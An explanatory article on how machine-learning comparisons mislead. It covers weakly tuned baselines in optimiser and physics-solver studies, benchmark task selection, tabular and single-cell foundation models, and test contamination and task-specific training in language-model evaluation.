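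Qiu and colleagues dispute the finding that the advantage shrinks as models grow. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a network gets wider, so that settings tuned on a small model also suit a large one. With these rules, Muon, Soap and the older matrix-based optimiser Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled the settings incorrectly, the advantage quickly vanished. They suspect that badly scaled settings explain much of the disagreement between studies.

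Wen and colleagues' own records are consistent with this explanation. At 1.2 billion parameters, they checked AdamW's predicted settings with a full search and found them within 0.003 of the best. They did not repeat the search for the other optimisers. For the smallest amount of data, they list twenty runs for AdamW, two for Muon and one for Soap. The Soap run finished behind AdamW, although Soap led on every larger amount. Part of the decline from 1.3 to 1.1 could therefore be due to unequal tuning in AdamW's favour. Both studies found that matrix-based optimisers are faster on small models, but neither found a speedup close to a factor of two. Both tested only models below 1.5 billion parameters, while developers have used Muon on models with a trillion.

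### A controlled comparison on diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to restore deliberately corrupted data, and can then generate new text or images from pure noise. Developers of diffusion models for text had mostly copied the optimiser AdamW and its settings from earlier papers. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with six alternatives on four tasks, using the same procedure to search for each optimiser's settings. Each optimiser got 100 trials on two of the tasks and 50 on the other two. The trials ran for a fifth of the full training length, and the team then trained the best setting in full three times, with different random seeds.

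On Wikipedia text, three alternatives tied with AdamW and three did worse. On photographs of faces, five did worse and the result for one was inconclusive. On descriptions of small molecules, three alternatives consistently beat AdamW, but only by 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

On the fourth task, news sentences, the newer methods did improve on AdamW. AdamW finished with a perplexity of 68.2, Muon with 61.6 and a related method, MARS-M, with 62.2. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better, and changing the random seed moved these scores by less than a point. However, the team trained for 30,000 steps, 3 percent of the length used in the original research on this kind of model, and the curves were still falling when they stopped, so Muon may only reach the same perplexity sooner.

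The ranking of the optimisers also changed from task to task. Soap came second on Wikipedia text, first on molecules, fifth on news and fourth on faces. A researcher who tuned every optimiser fairly but tested on only one task could have published any of those ranks as a finding about Soap.

### Machine learning for fluid equations

In the optimiser studies, the weak baseline was a good method with bad settings. In computational physics, researchers have also chosen the wrong method as the baseline. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change over space and time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid and approximate the solution on it. A finer grid gives a more accurate solution but takes longer to compute. Since about 2016, many researchers have trained neural networks to solve these equations faster.

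Two physicists at Princeton, McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed this research for equations related to fluids. They found 82 papers that compared a learned solver's speed with a standard one's, and 76 of them claimed that the learned solver won. They judged each of the 76 by two rules:

1. Compare the two solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time.
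2. Compare against an efficient standard method for that equation.

The first rule is needed because a standard solver runs faster but less accurately on a coarser grid. Researchers often compared the speed of a much less accurate network with that of the very accurate solver that had produced its training data. This comparison would also show a large speedup for the same solver on a coarser grid. The second rule is harder to follow because the fastest method depends on the equation, and even specialists find it difficult to predict.

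Sixty of the 76 papers, or 79 percent, broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful, and 14 made a fair comparison. Two people made these judgements, but they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. Papers with a fair comparison tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline. In seven, the standard solver now won. Five of the ten show how far the results moved:

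| Equation | Published result for the learned solver | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Navier–Stokes, another paper | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

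In the first row, the published comparison used a standard solver on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. McGreivy and Hakim replaced it with a different method on a grid of 7 by 7. The learned solver was still faster, but its advantage was less than a hundredth of the published figure.

They also looked for signs that researchers were leaving out bad results. In a random sample of the wider literature, 232 abstracts mentioned an experiment's results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both good and bad, and none mentioned only bad.

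They then took 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which put the equation into the training objective and are known to be far slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. Only 5 of the 60 compared speeds in the abstract, and only 7 did so anywhere. Of the 76 papers whose solver had apparently won, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 76 came from a review that included only papers that compared speeds. Some of the 60 teams may also have cared about something other than speed. But it is hard to believe that 53 would have said nothing about speed if their method had been fast.

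McGreivy, in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, describes how this happens without dishonesty. As a doctoral student, he tried a physics-informed network on a very simple equation that the original paper had not covered, and it needed extensive tuning to produce an answer that looked right. No amount of tuning gave a decent solution to slightly more complex equations. The method's inventors had also found equations on which it failed, but had not shown them. He presented his own failures only on a poster at an obscure conference. By his account, four years passed before anyone published a paper on how the method fails.

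Stephan Hoyer, who led a team at Google Research that had independently reached similar conclusions, said the review summed up why he had moved on to weather and climate. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI-driven simulations, argued that learned solvers may do better on complex industrial problems. The review cannot rule that out, because it excluded weather, solid materials and equations with very many dimensions, and it mostly replicated results on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, where standard solvers have been refined for decades.

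### Equal budgets, curves and competitions

The simplest remedy is to give every method the same number of trials, as Bolatov and colleagues did. In the example of two equally good methods, 50 trials each would give both an expected 74.5. But the same number of trials can take longer for one method than for another. On the photographs of faces, Soap's steps took almost three times as long as AdamW's. A method with seven hyperparameters also needs more trials to search them thoroughly than a method with three.

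Comparing two methods at a single budget can also hide the fact that their ranking depends on the number of trials. Suppose scores are normally distributed across settings, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2 for method A, and a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 4 for method B. With 5 trials each, the expected best score is 72.3 for A and 70.7 for B. With 27 trials they tie at 74, and with 100 trials B leads by 76 to 75. Researchers should therefore report the expected best score as a function of the number of trials. They can estimate it from the trials they have already run by drawing random subsets of each size and averaging the subsets' best scores.

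McGreivy and Hakim also want changes in publishing. Journals could review a proposed experiment before anyone runs it and promise to publish the result either way. Funders could pay scientists to pose unsolved problems, for which no weak baseline exists.

Another remedy is to have a third party run the comparison. AlgoPerf is a competition for training algorithms, organised by a working group of the industry body MLCommons. The organisers measure how long each submitted algorithm takes to train several networks to a target score on identical hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first round, which had 18 entries from ten teams and eight tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. Entrants could not adapt their settings to a task by hand. In one track, they supplied a single range of settings for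 all the tasks. For each task, the organisers drew five settings from that range and counted the fastest, then repeated this five times and took the median. In the other track, training time included any time the algorithm spent tuning itself. To discourage entrants from fitting the known tasks too closely, the organisers also ran altered versions of them, and an algorithm that failed on an altered version lost its credit for the original.

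A version of Shampoo won the first track, training about 28 percent faster on average than a well-tuned relative of AdamW. Only one entry in the second track, a variant called Schedule-Free AdamW, beat the baseline, by about 8 percent. These gains are closer to Wen and colleagues' figures than to the doubled speeds reported in earlier papers. Scoring the entries took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each, or more than five years on one such machine.

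Even when a competition applies the same rules to everyone, its entrants differ in skill. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second track's next round, which had 13 entries and nine tasks. Two versions of Muon by different implementers scored 0.28 and 0.42, and better settings accounted for most of the difference. Second place went to an entry named after a newer optimiser, AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average to AdamW and phases it in over a warm-up period. The entrants had set that period to 500,000 steps, but the tasks ran for at most about 113,000, so the slow average never took effect and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. A version of AdEMAMix that did use the slow average came twelfth.

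### Ease of tuning as a merit

One objection to equal tuning budgets is that some methods need less tuning, and a comparison should reward them for it. This objection has some merit, because a company that can afford one large training run has no use for an optimiser that performs well only after a hundred tries.

To measure how much this matters, the 2026 AlgoPerf study ran four optimisers with 100 settings each on nine tasks, then compared the best single setting for all the tasks with the best setting for each task. It scored each run by dividing the time allowed by the time the run took, or was projected to take, to reach the target, so a score of 2 means reaching the target in half the time allowed.

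| Optimiser | Hyperparameters searched | Best single setting | Best setting per task | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 65.5% |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47.0% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61.4% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 | 41.5% |

Muon is clearly the fastest optimiser when it can be tuned for each task, and NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, is slightly ahead when one setting has to work for every task. DiLoCo's best result is the weakest, but only 1 percent of its settings did very badly, against 70 percent or more for each of the others, and it had the best expected score with five trials or fewer. These figures depend on the ranges the team drew the settings from, since a narrower range around good values would make any optimiser look easier to tune.

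Ease of tuning does not justify the comparisons that Wen and colleagues criticised, though. If a new method is easy to tune, it should win when both methods get five trials, and its inventors can show this by plotting performance against the number of trials. Many of them instead searched for settings that suited the new method and ran AdamW on a recipe from 2020.

AdamW also benefits from earlier tuning that nobody counts in its budget. Thousands of people have used it for years, so researchers already know roughly where the good settings are. A new optimiser given the same number of trials may lose only because researchers know less about how to tune it. This shared experience is a fair reason to choose AdamW today, but it doesn't show that AdamW is the better algorithm, because people would learn as much about the new one if they used it for as long.

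## How the choice of tasks favours general-purpose methods

Even when methods get equal tuning, their ranking can depend on the tasks, as Soap's did in the comparison of optimisers for diffusion models. An average over a large suite still depends on which tasks were chosen, and the usual ways of choosing them favour general-purpose methods, meaning methods designed to work across many problems with little adaptation.

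Benchmark makers want tasks that separate good methods from bad ones. If every current method scores close to chance on a task, they have little reason to keep it, because it uses computing time and hardly affects the ranking. Each such decision is sensible, but together they leave a suite of problems on which the dominant methods already make progress. *Beyond IID* (2026), a study of prediction from tables of data, describes this in its own field, where developers rely on standard benchmarks that mostly cover tasks the newest models already excel at and leave out the hardest cases.

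An average can also hide a domain where a method fails. The review *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) cites a language model's results on two kinds of question about genetic variants. The model was right 90 percent of the time when it had to name a disease from a written description of the gene and its pathway, but only 49 percent of the time, about chance, when it had to judge from a DNA sequence whether a variant was harmful. The average of 69.5 percent is a poor guide to either skill.

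Specialist programs are often missing from benchmark suites. A program built to forecast electricity demand has no score on translation or chemistry, so it has no average across the suite and no place on the leaderboard. The winner is then the best of the generalists, which could still be worse in every domain than that domain's specialist. Even within one domain, researchers can leave out the most relevant competitor. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, describes a test in which Tan and colleagues took three widely cited forecasting systems built around language models and removed the language model from each. The much smaller systems that remained did as well as the originals or better.

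### The benchmark lottery

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) argued that a method's success depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. The invented scores below show how this can work. Method A is a general-purpose network trained on web photographs, and method B has extra parts for medical images.

| Task | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday photographs | 80 | 74 |
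| Product pictures | 78 | 73 |
| Street scenes | 76 | 72 |
| Medical scans | 50 | 69 |
| Average of all four | 71 | 72 |
| Average without medical scans | 78 | 73 |

If the organisers drop the scans because most popular methods do badly on them, A goes from one point behind to five points ahead.

With n equally weighted tasks and an average lead of D points, dropping a task on which the leader is ahead by d points changes the lead to (nD − d)/(n − 1). The leader falls behind if d is greater than nD. B leads by 1 point on average over four tasks and by 19 on the scans, so without the scans its lead becomes (4 − 19)/3, or −5. In a large suite, dropping one task is unlikely to change the order, but leaving out a whole field can. With 50 tasks and a one-point average lead, dropping a single task reverses the order only if the leader is ahead by more than 50 points on that task. Dropping ten medical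 tasks at once reverses it if the leader is ahead by more than 5 points on average across those ten.

Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked existing models on subsets of SuperGLUE, a suite of language tasks, and of a suite of image tasks. The order depended on the subset, as it did with subsets of Atari games. Rankings can reverse like this only when the methods have different strengths. The landmark image classifiers that Salaudeen and Hardt retrained kept their order on a new dataset, probably because they were all similar networks doing the same kind of task.

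### Tabular foundation models

Hospitals, banks and shops keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each patient or customer and a column for each fact about them. The usual task is to predict one column from the others. For years, the standard tools were gradient-boosting methods such as XGBoost, which train many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

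A foundation model is a network trained once on broad data so that people can reuse it for many tasks. The best-known one for tables is TabPFN, which was trained on a huge number of artificial tables. A user gives it labelled and unlabelled rows, and it predicts the missing labels without further training.

This works best on small tables, probably because a method with little data has to rely on assumptions. TabPFN has learned good assumptions from its artificial tables, while a decision tree starts with hardly any. Suppose, for illustration, that those assumptions are worth 200 rows of real data. They then make up half of the evidence when the table has 200 rows, but only 0.2 percent when it has 100,000.

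The new rows also have to resemble the labelled ones. Statisticians call rows independent and identically distributed, or IID, when they all come from the same source and none depends on another. Benchmark makers usually imitate this by splitting a table at random, but whether that is right depends on the use. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people with the same record of card payments. A random split is a fair test for the person who wants to find past frauds that nobody noticed, but the person who wants to stop frauds as they happen needs test rows that come later than the training rows. A third option, the grouped split, keeps all the rows from one hospital, for instance, on the same side, to measure how well a model will do at a hospital it has never seen.

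*Beyond IID* examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142 that represented real applications and suited one of these three splits. It ran three tabular foundation models, including TabPFN-2.6 and its rival TabICLv2, without adapting them to each table. It compared these with eight traditional methods, trying 25 random settings for each and combining the resulting models. Several of the researchers build TabPFN or TabICL, so they had no motive to make those models look weak.

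The foundation models were significantly better than every traditional method on 50 percent of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best traditional method on another 20 percent. The traditional methods were clearly better on the remaining 30 percent (42 datasets).

The foundation models also trailed on data split by time, but this may be because those datasets were more often large. Of the datasets split by time, 57 percent had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8 percent of the others. When the team estimated the effect of each property separately, only having more than 100,000 rows and having a grouped split significantly hurt the foundation models' rank. The results therefore don't show that change over time itself puts these models at a disadvantage.

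The finding about size looks solid, even though two of the three foundation models did not run on the 22 largest datasets and the team gave them the scores of a basic traditional method instead. The foundation models were still far behind when the team compared only models that could run at that size, including the newer TabPFN-3.

The finding about groups is less certain. In some grouped datasets, the team deleted the column that identified the group so that models couldn't memorise it. Leaving the column in changed the ranking considerably, and TabPFN-2.6 did much better. The choice of split still clearly matters. When the team used random splits on two grouped datasets, the rankings agreed only partly with those from the proper splits (correlations of 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 means the same order). A hospital could therefore choose the wrong model if it relied on a benchmark that splits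 every table at random.

### Single-cell models against sums and averages

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a gene in living cells, which they call a perturbation, and measure how the activity of other genes changes. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs, so nobody can test every combination. Several groups have trained foundation models on measurements from millions of individual cells, and the developers of two of these models, scGPT and scFoundation, claimed that their models could predict the results of such experiments.

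Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other neural networks. For the first test, they used an experiment in which researchers had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The main baseline needed no training on pairs, since it simply added the two separate effects:

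predicted activity = activity after A + activity after B − activity in untreated cells

If a gene's activity is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after perturbing A and 5.5 after perturbing B (on a logarithmic scale), the formula predicts 6.5 after perturbing both. Every model's error was substantially larger than the formula's. The formula cannot predict cases where perturbing two genes together has a different effect from what their separate effects suggest, so the team also tested whether the models could. They found 5,035 such cases in the data, and no model was better at identifying them than a baseline that always predicted no change.

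The second test was on single genes that the models had not seen perturbed. The baselines were the average result over all the training perturbations and a small linear model. None of the neural networks consistently beat either one. The only consistent winner was the linear model after it had learned from perturbations in a different type of cell. Training on ordinary measurements of millions of cells helped very little.

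The models' developers had reported better results partly because they compared their models with methods that were easier to beat. One of these methods was never designed for unseen genes, and the linear model in scGPT's comparison seems to have defaulted to predicting no change for such genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers to review the study's code, which makes misuse of the models less likely to explain the difference in results. However, the study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

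Other tasks have given similar results. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) tested a simple method on tasks that the makers of TranscriptFormer, a foundation model, had used to demonstrate its abilities. The method ranks the genes in each cell by activity, averages the labelled cells of each type into a profile, and gives a new cell the label of the profile it fits best. One task was to label testis cells from one mammal using labelled cells from another. The simple method scored 0.679 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.639 for the best foundation model and 0.515 for TranscriptFormer. TranscriptFormer did better on human cells from 26 tissues, scoring 0.911 against 0.887. On recognising cells infected with the virus that causes COVID-19, the simple method scored 0.850, better than most foundation models and close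 to TranscriptFormer.

Souza and Mehta did, however, vary their simple method between tasks, adding steps for the human tissues and more for the infected cells, while each foundation model supplied the same frozen representation every time. Their results show that these tasks can be done without a huge network, but not that one simple method suits them all.

Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026), in *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*, fixed the baseline, the data splits and the criteria for success before testing the first of three foundation models, so that they couldn't choose the rules after seeing the results. They then applied the same rules to the other two models. The task was to predict how strongly cells respond to a perturbation. The best model, Geneformer, explained 79.4 percent of the variance in one dataset and 83.6 percent in the other,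 while a baseline that used gene activity directly explained 76.5 and 83.1 percent. Neither result met the criteria for a clear win, and the other two models did worse than the baseline. All three did far better than random numbers, so they had learned something real. The baseline may have had an advantage, because Shoeibi and Yousefi calculated the response strength from the same gene measurements that it used.

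### The reply about calibrated metrics

Defenders of the neural networks blame the scoring rule. Most genes barely respond to a perturbation, so an ordinary error measure mostly adds up noise from those genes. Suppose a perturbation changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each. A model predicts all 20 changes, but with a typical error of 0.2 on every gene, so its total squared error is 1,000 × 0.04, or 40. Predicting no change is wrong by one unit on only 20 genes, for a total of 20, so it scores better. If each of the 20 genes that respond counts 50 times as much as the others, the model's error becomes about 79 and the no-change prediction's becomes 1,000.

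Miller and colleagues, in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, checked 13 metrics on 14 datasets by comparing the scores of an uninformative prediction and a deliberately good one. This good prediction, or positive control, essentially comes from resampling cells that had the same perturbation, as Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*. A metric that hardly separates the two predictions is poorly calibrated, and squared error often was. On the well-calibrated metrics, deep learning models beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear baseline, and sometimes even the sum of the two separate effects.

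This weakens the claim that the networks learn nothing useful, but it gives less support to foundation models in particular. Li, You and colleagues (2026) compared methods using 25 datasets and 24 metrics in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*. When they compared predicted and measured gene activity directly, correlations were above 0.95 on most datasets and the methods differed little. When they looked at which genes had changed, PerturbNet, which isn't a foundation model, did best. Fine-tuned foundation models tended to make predictions too close to the average, and no method was reliable on new types of cell.

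The size of the datasets matters too. One popular dataset has about 70,000 cells but only 87 distinct perturbations, according to *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction*, so models have little to generalise from. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from foundation models on the gene-pair data that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used. But on a collection with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, some models clearly beat the simple baselines, even on an ordinary error measure. The team works at GenBio AI, which builds foundation models, but its own models did not perform best. The ten best representations all came from existing biological knowledge, such as maps of which proteins interact or written descriptions of genes.

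### ImageNet architectures on practical images

An older test from computer vision used tasks that nobody had chosen for comparing models. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, in *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (2023), took networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57 to 83 percent and trained them further on six practical datasets, including wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, satellite images and pictures of diseased cassava leaves. On several of the six, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. On some tasks, training on altered copies of the images helped where a better architecture did not.

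Earlier studies had found a closer link between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on other datasets, but they mostly used images that, like ImageNet's, came from the web. Developers have since moved to image models trained on far larger web collections, so the 2023 result applies mainly to the architectures that competed on ImageNet in the decade after AlexNet.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that make good use of computation, mainly search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but the gain levels off while computation keeps getting cheaper, and the added knowledge can complicate a method in ways that make extra computation harder to use. His examples were Go, speech recognition, computer vision and chess, where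 massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The hidden Markov model's victory in DARPA's speech contests follows the same pattern.

On this view, choosing tasks on which general methods make progress is a reasonable bet on the future. A specialised method's lead today is also not evidence against Sutton's view, since he expects such methods to lead at first.

TabPFN is a good recent example for his side. It has no built-in knowledge of medicine or banking, yet it competes with methods that people have refined for decades and tune for each table. Tabular foundation models also need far fewer resources to set up than tuned rivals, but more to make predictions. Rezaee notes that TabPFN's approach also works for forecasting with only light data preparation, and can compete with well-tuned networks for graphs. Protein models are another example. According to Cai and colleagues, networks trained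 only to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences learned which parts of a protein touch when it folds.

But making these models larger has not consistently improved their predictions of what a mutation does. Rezaee also points out that researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry each tried treating their data as text, found it insufficient, and put explicit structure back in. Even TabPFN is general only within tables. Sutton's examples also come from a few fields where general methods had already won by the time he wrote. Chess and Go have exact rules and unlimited practice games, which cell biology lacks. Still, many experts in Sutton's fields had been confident that human knowledge was indispensable, so the success of general methods there deserves some weight.

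### A temporary lag or a lasting limit

A single comparison cannot show whether a general method is temporarily or permanently behind. Suppose a specialist's error rate is 10·C^(−0.05) percent and a general method's is 20·C^(−0.1) percent, where C is compute as a multiple of today's amount. The general method starts with twice the error but improves faster, and the two meet at 5 percent when C reaches 2^20, or about a million. If the data lack something the general method needs, its error might instead be 6 + 14·C^(−0.1) percent. It would still start at 20 percent, but it would stay above the specialist's error however much compute was added.

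After a thousandfold increase in compute, the general method's error would be about 10 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second, while the specialist's would be about 7. Researchers could therefore distinguish a lag from a limit long before the curves met, by measuring both methods at several scales on a fixed set of tasks and retuning the specialist each time. Sutton's argument is testable only with such a forecast, because "eventually" doesn't specify when the general method should win.

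The evidence is mixed on whether the weakness on large tables is temporary. The first TabPFN, from 2022, was meant for about 1,000 training rows. TabPFN-3 can run on more than 100,000 but is not yet competitive at that size. If its successors catch up on the same 22 large datasets, the weakness was temporary. For grouped data, developers could train a model on artificial tables that contain groups. If the model still trailed on new hospitals, even with more training, a lasting limit of the approach would be more likely.

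In single-cell biology, repeated measurements differ, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Cole and colleagues estimated this limit and found that, in one cell line, the best representation closed 77 percent of the gap between the average baseline and the limit. Larger versions of one model trained on cell measurements did better, which suggests that such models may only be behind for now. But representations built on existing knowledge still outperformed that model, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got better predictions from perturbation data than from data on millions of ordinary cells. If that continues as the models grow, computation alone will not be enough, and progress will depend on how many perturbation experiments biologists can afford to run.

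## Test leakage, training for the test and faulty test items

Even when a benchmark's tasks are well chosen, a language model's score can mislead in four ways. The model's training data may have included the test questions, which is called contamination. The model may have been trained on similar questions when the models it is compared with were not. Some of the questions may be faulty. The score may also depend on the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory during the test. No single check detects all four problems. For example, testing with new questions exposes contamination but not training on similar questions, because that training helps with new questions too.

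### Searching for leaked questions

Developers usually look for contamination by comparing their training text with the test. They commonly split each test question into runs of n consecutive words, called n-grams, and remove any training document that shares too many of them. This catches copies but misses paraphrases, because changing one word alters every run that contains it. For example, a 20-word question contains 13 runs of eight words, and changing only the eighth and sixteenth words alters all 13.

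Searching for shorter runs of matching words catches more paraphrases but also flags unrelated text, since thousands of problems contain a phrase like "how many does she have left". Some developers therefore compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then have to decide how similar two embeddings must be to count as a match, which is hard because two different problems about sharing sweets may have more similar embeddings than a problem and its disguised copy.

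*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks for test leakage with exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. It compares 1,535 training tasks for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line, with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. That makes about 5 million pairs, far fewer than the same check would need on the web text used to pretrain a model. The comparison left out the reference answers, so it would not catch a training task that gave away only an answer.

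Outsiders can rarely run such checks, because few companies publish their training text, but they can question the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated version of this. For each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave its model GPT-5 the task's description, official fix and tests. GPT-5 then questioned another model over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much the answers revealed about the task, and another checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the solution in its questions.

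GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of some fixes. Given only the identifier for one task, Gemini recited parts of the description and the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI did not publish a count of contaminated tasks, so the results show that questions leaked but not how much the leaks raised scores.

### GSM1k and dated problems

Researchers can measure the effect on scores by writing a new test that matches the old one and checking whether scores fall, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did the same for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic. The new test is called GSM1k.

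People wrote the new problems without help from language models, after seeing three examples from GSM8K. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every review. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that their answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

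A drop in scores means little if the new test is harder, so the team checked for this in three ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both tests.

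Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, than on GSM8K. A score of 80 percent on GSM1k has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance could explain a gap of two or three points but not one of eight. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even the models with a large gap had learned some arithmetic, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

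The leading models may have avoided the gap because their developers removed leaked questions more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

They also looked for direct signs of memorisation. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and these probabilities tend to be higher if the model trained on that text. For each model, the team summed the logarithms of the probabilities over GSM8K's test questions, then divided by the number of characters to allow comparison between models that split text differently. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

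Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models were exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test questions fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second network that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this network passed on the reasoning from GSM8K but not the questions. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K problems and assigned the test high probability, yet had hardly any gap. A leak therefore does not always raise a score. Scores can also be too high without a leak, for example when developers collect training problems that resemble the test's or release whichever version of a model scores best on it.

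Some fields constantly produce new problems, which benchmarks can use instead of imitating an old test. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, for instance, keep adding tasks. If the tasks are dated, anyone can compare a model's score on those from before its training cut-off, the date of its newest training text, with its score on later ones. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of the earlier tasks and 45 percent of the later ones. The later tasks may be harder, but a second model whose cut-off precedes both sets can help separate difficulty from leakage. If it scores 50 and 47 percent, difficulty accounts for about 3 of the 15 points, which leaves up to 12 for leakage.

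### Giving every model the same practice

A model that has trained on half a million school maths problems will do well on GSM1k even if it has never seen a question from GSM8K. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". Developers do it when they add questions and answers to the pretraining text, or choose the mix of training text by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers don't consider this cheating, and they doubt that anyone could detect or ban it effectively. They propose giving all models the same task-specific training before comparing them.

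They tested the idea on 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The team split them at November 2023, because developers began to report these practices at about that time, and fitted this formula to their scores:

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the compute used in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Accuracy stays at the level of guessing until log C reaches the threshold c, then rises with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute.

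The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then trained every model on the same practice material for three passes. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. Afterwards the gap was 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

This much extra training might erase any difference between models, whatever its cause. To see whether practice alone could produce such a lead, the team gave the older models one pass through the practice material and compared them with copies that got none. The practised models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. When both groups then got the full practice, the gap fell to 0.6 points. Practice could therefore explain the newer models' lead, but the experiment can't rule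 out that they gained the same skills from better training text that nobody had chosen with tests in mind.

The newer models' lead on MMLU seems to have come mainly from being better at the multiple-choice format. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists all four options and the model names one. In a cloze test, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation. On ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense), which normally use the cloze format, older and newer models with equal compute did about equally well. When the team turned the same questions into multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. When it turned MMLU into a cloze test, their lead shrank to less than a point. If the newer models had memorised the questions and answers, they should have led in both formats.

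Giving every model the same practice before a test removes advantages in both multiple-choice technique, which has little use outside exams, and multi-step arithmetic, which is useful. An older model that can solve unfamiliar problems after training on 600,000 examples has learned something real. The adjusted comparison suits a company that plans to train a base model further on its own work, because it will supply the practice anyway. The unadjusted score matters to someone who wants to use a model as it comes, provided that the test resembles the intended use.

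Lack of practice can also hide a capability. Before the extra training, Pythia models of every size scored no better than guessing on either test. Afterwards, they did about as well as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models with the same compute. Among older models, MMLU scores first rose above chance at roughly 10^22 computing operations, but training on 64,000 practice questions lowered that threshold to about a twentieth. Researchers call the sudden appearance of an ability at some scale emergence. Much of what looked like emergence here came from smaller models' lack of practice at answering the questions.

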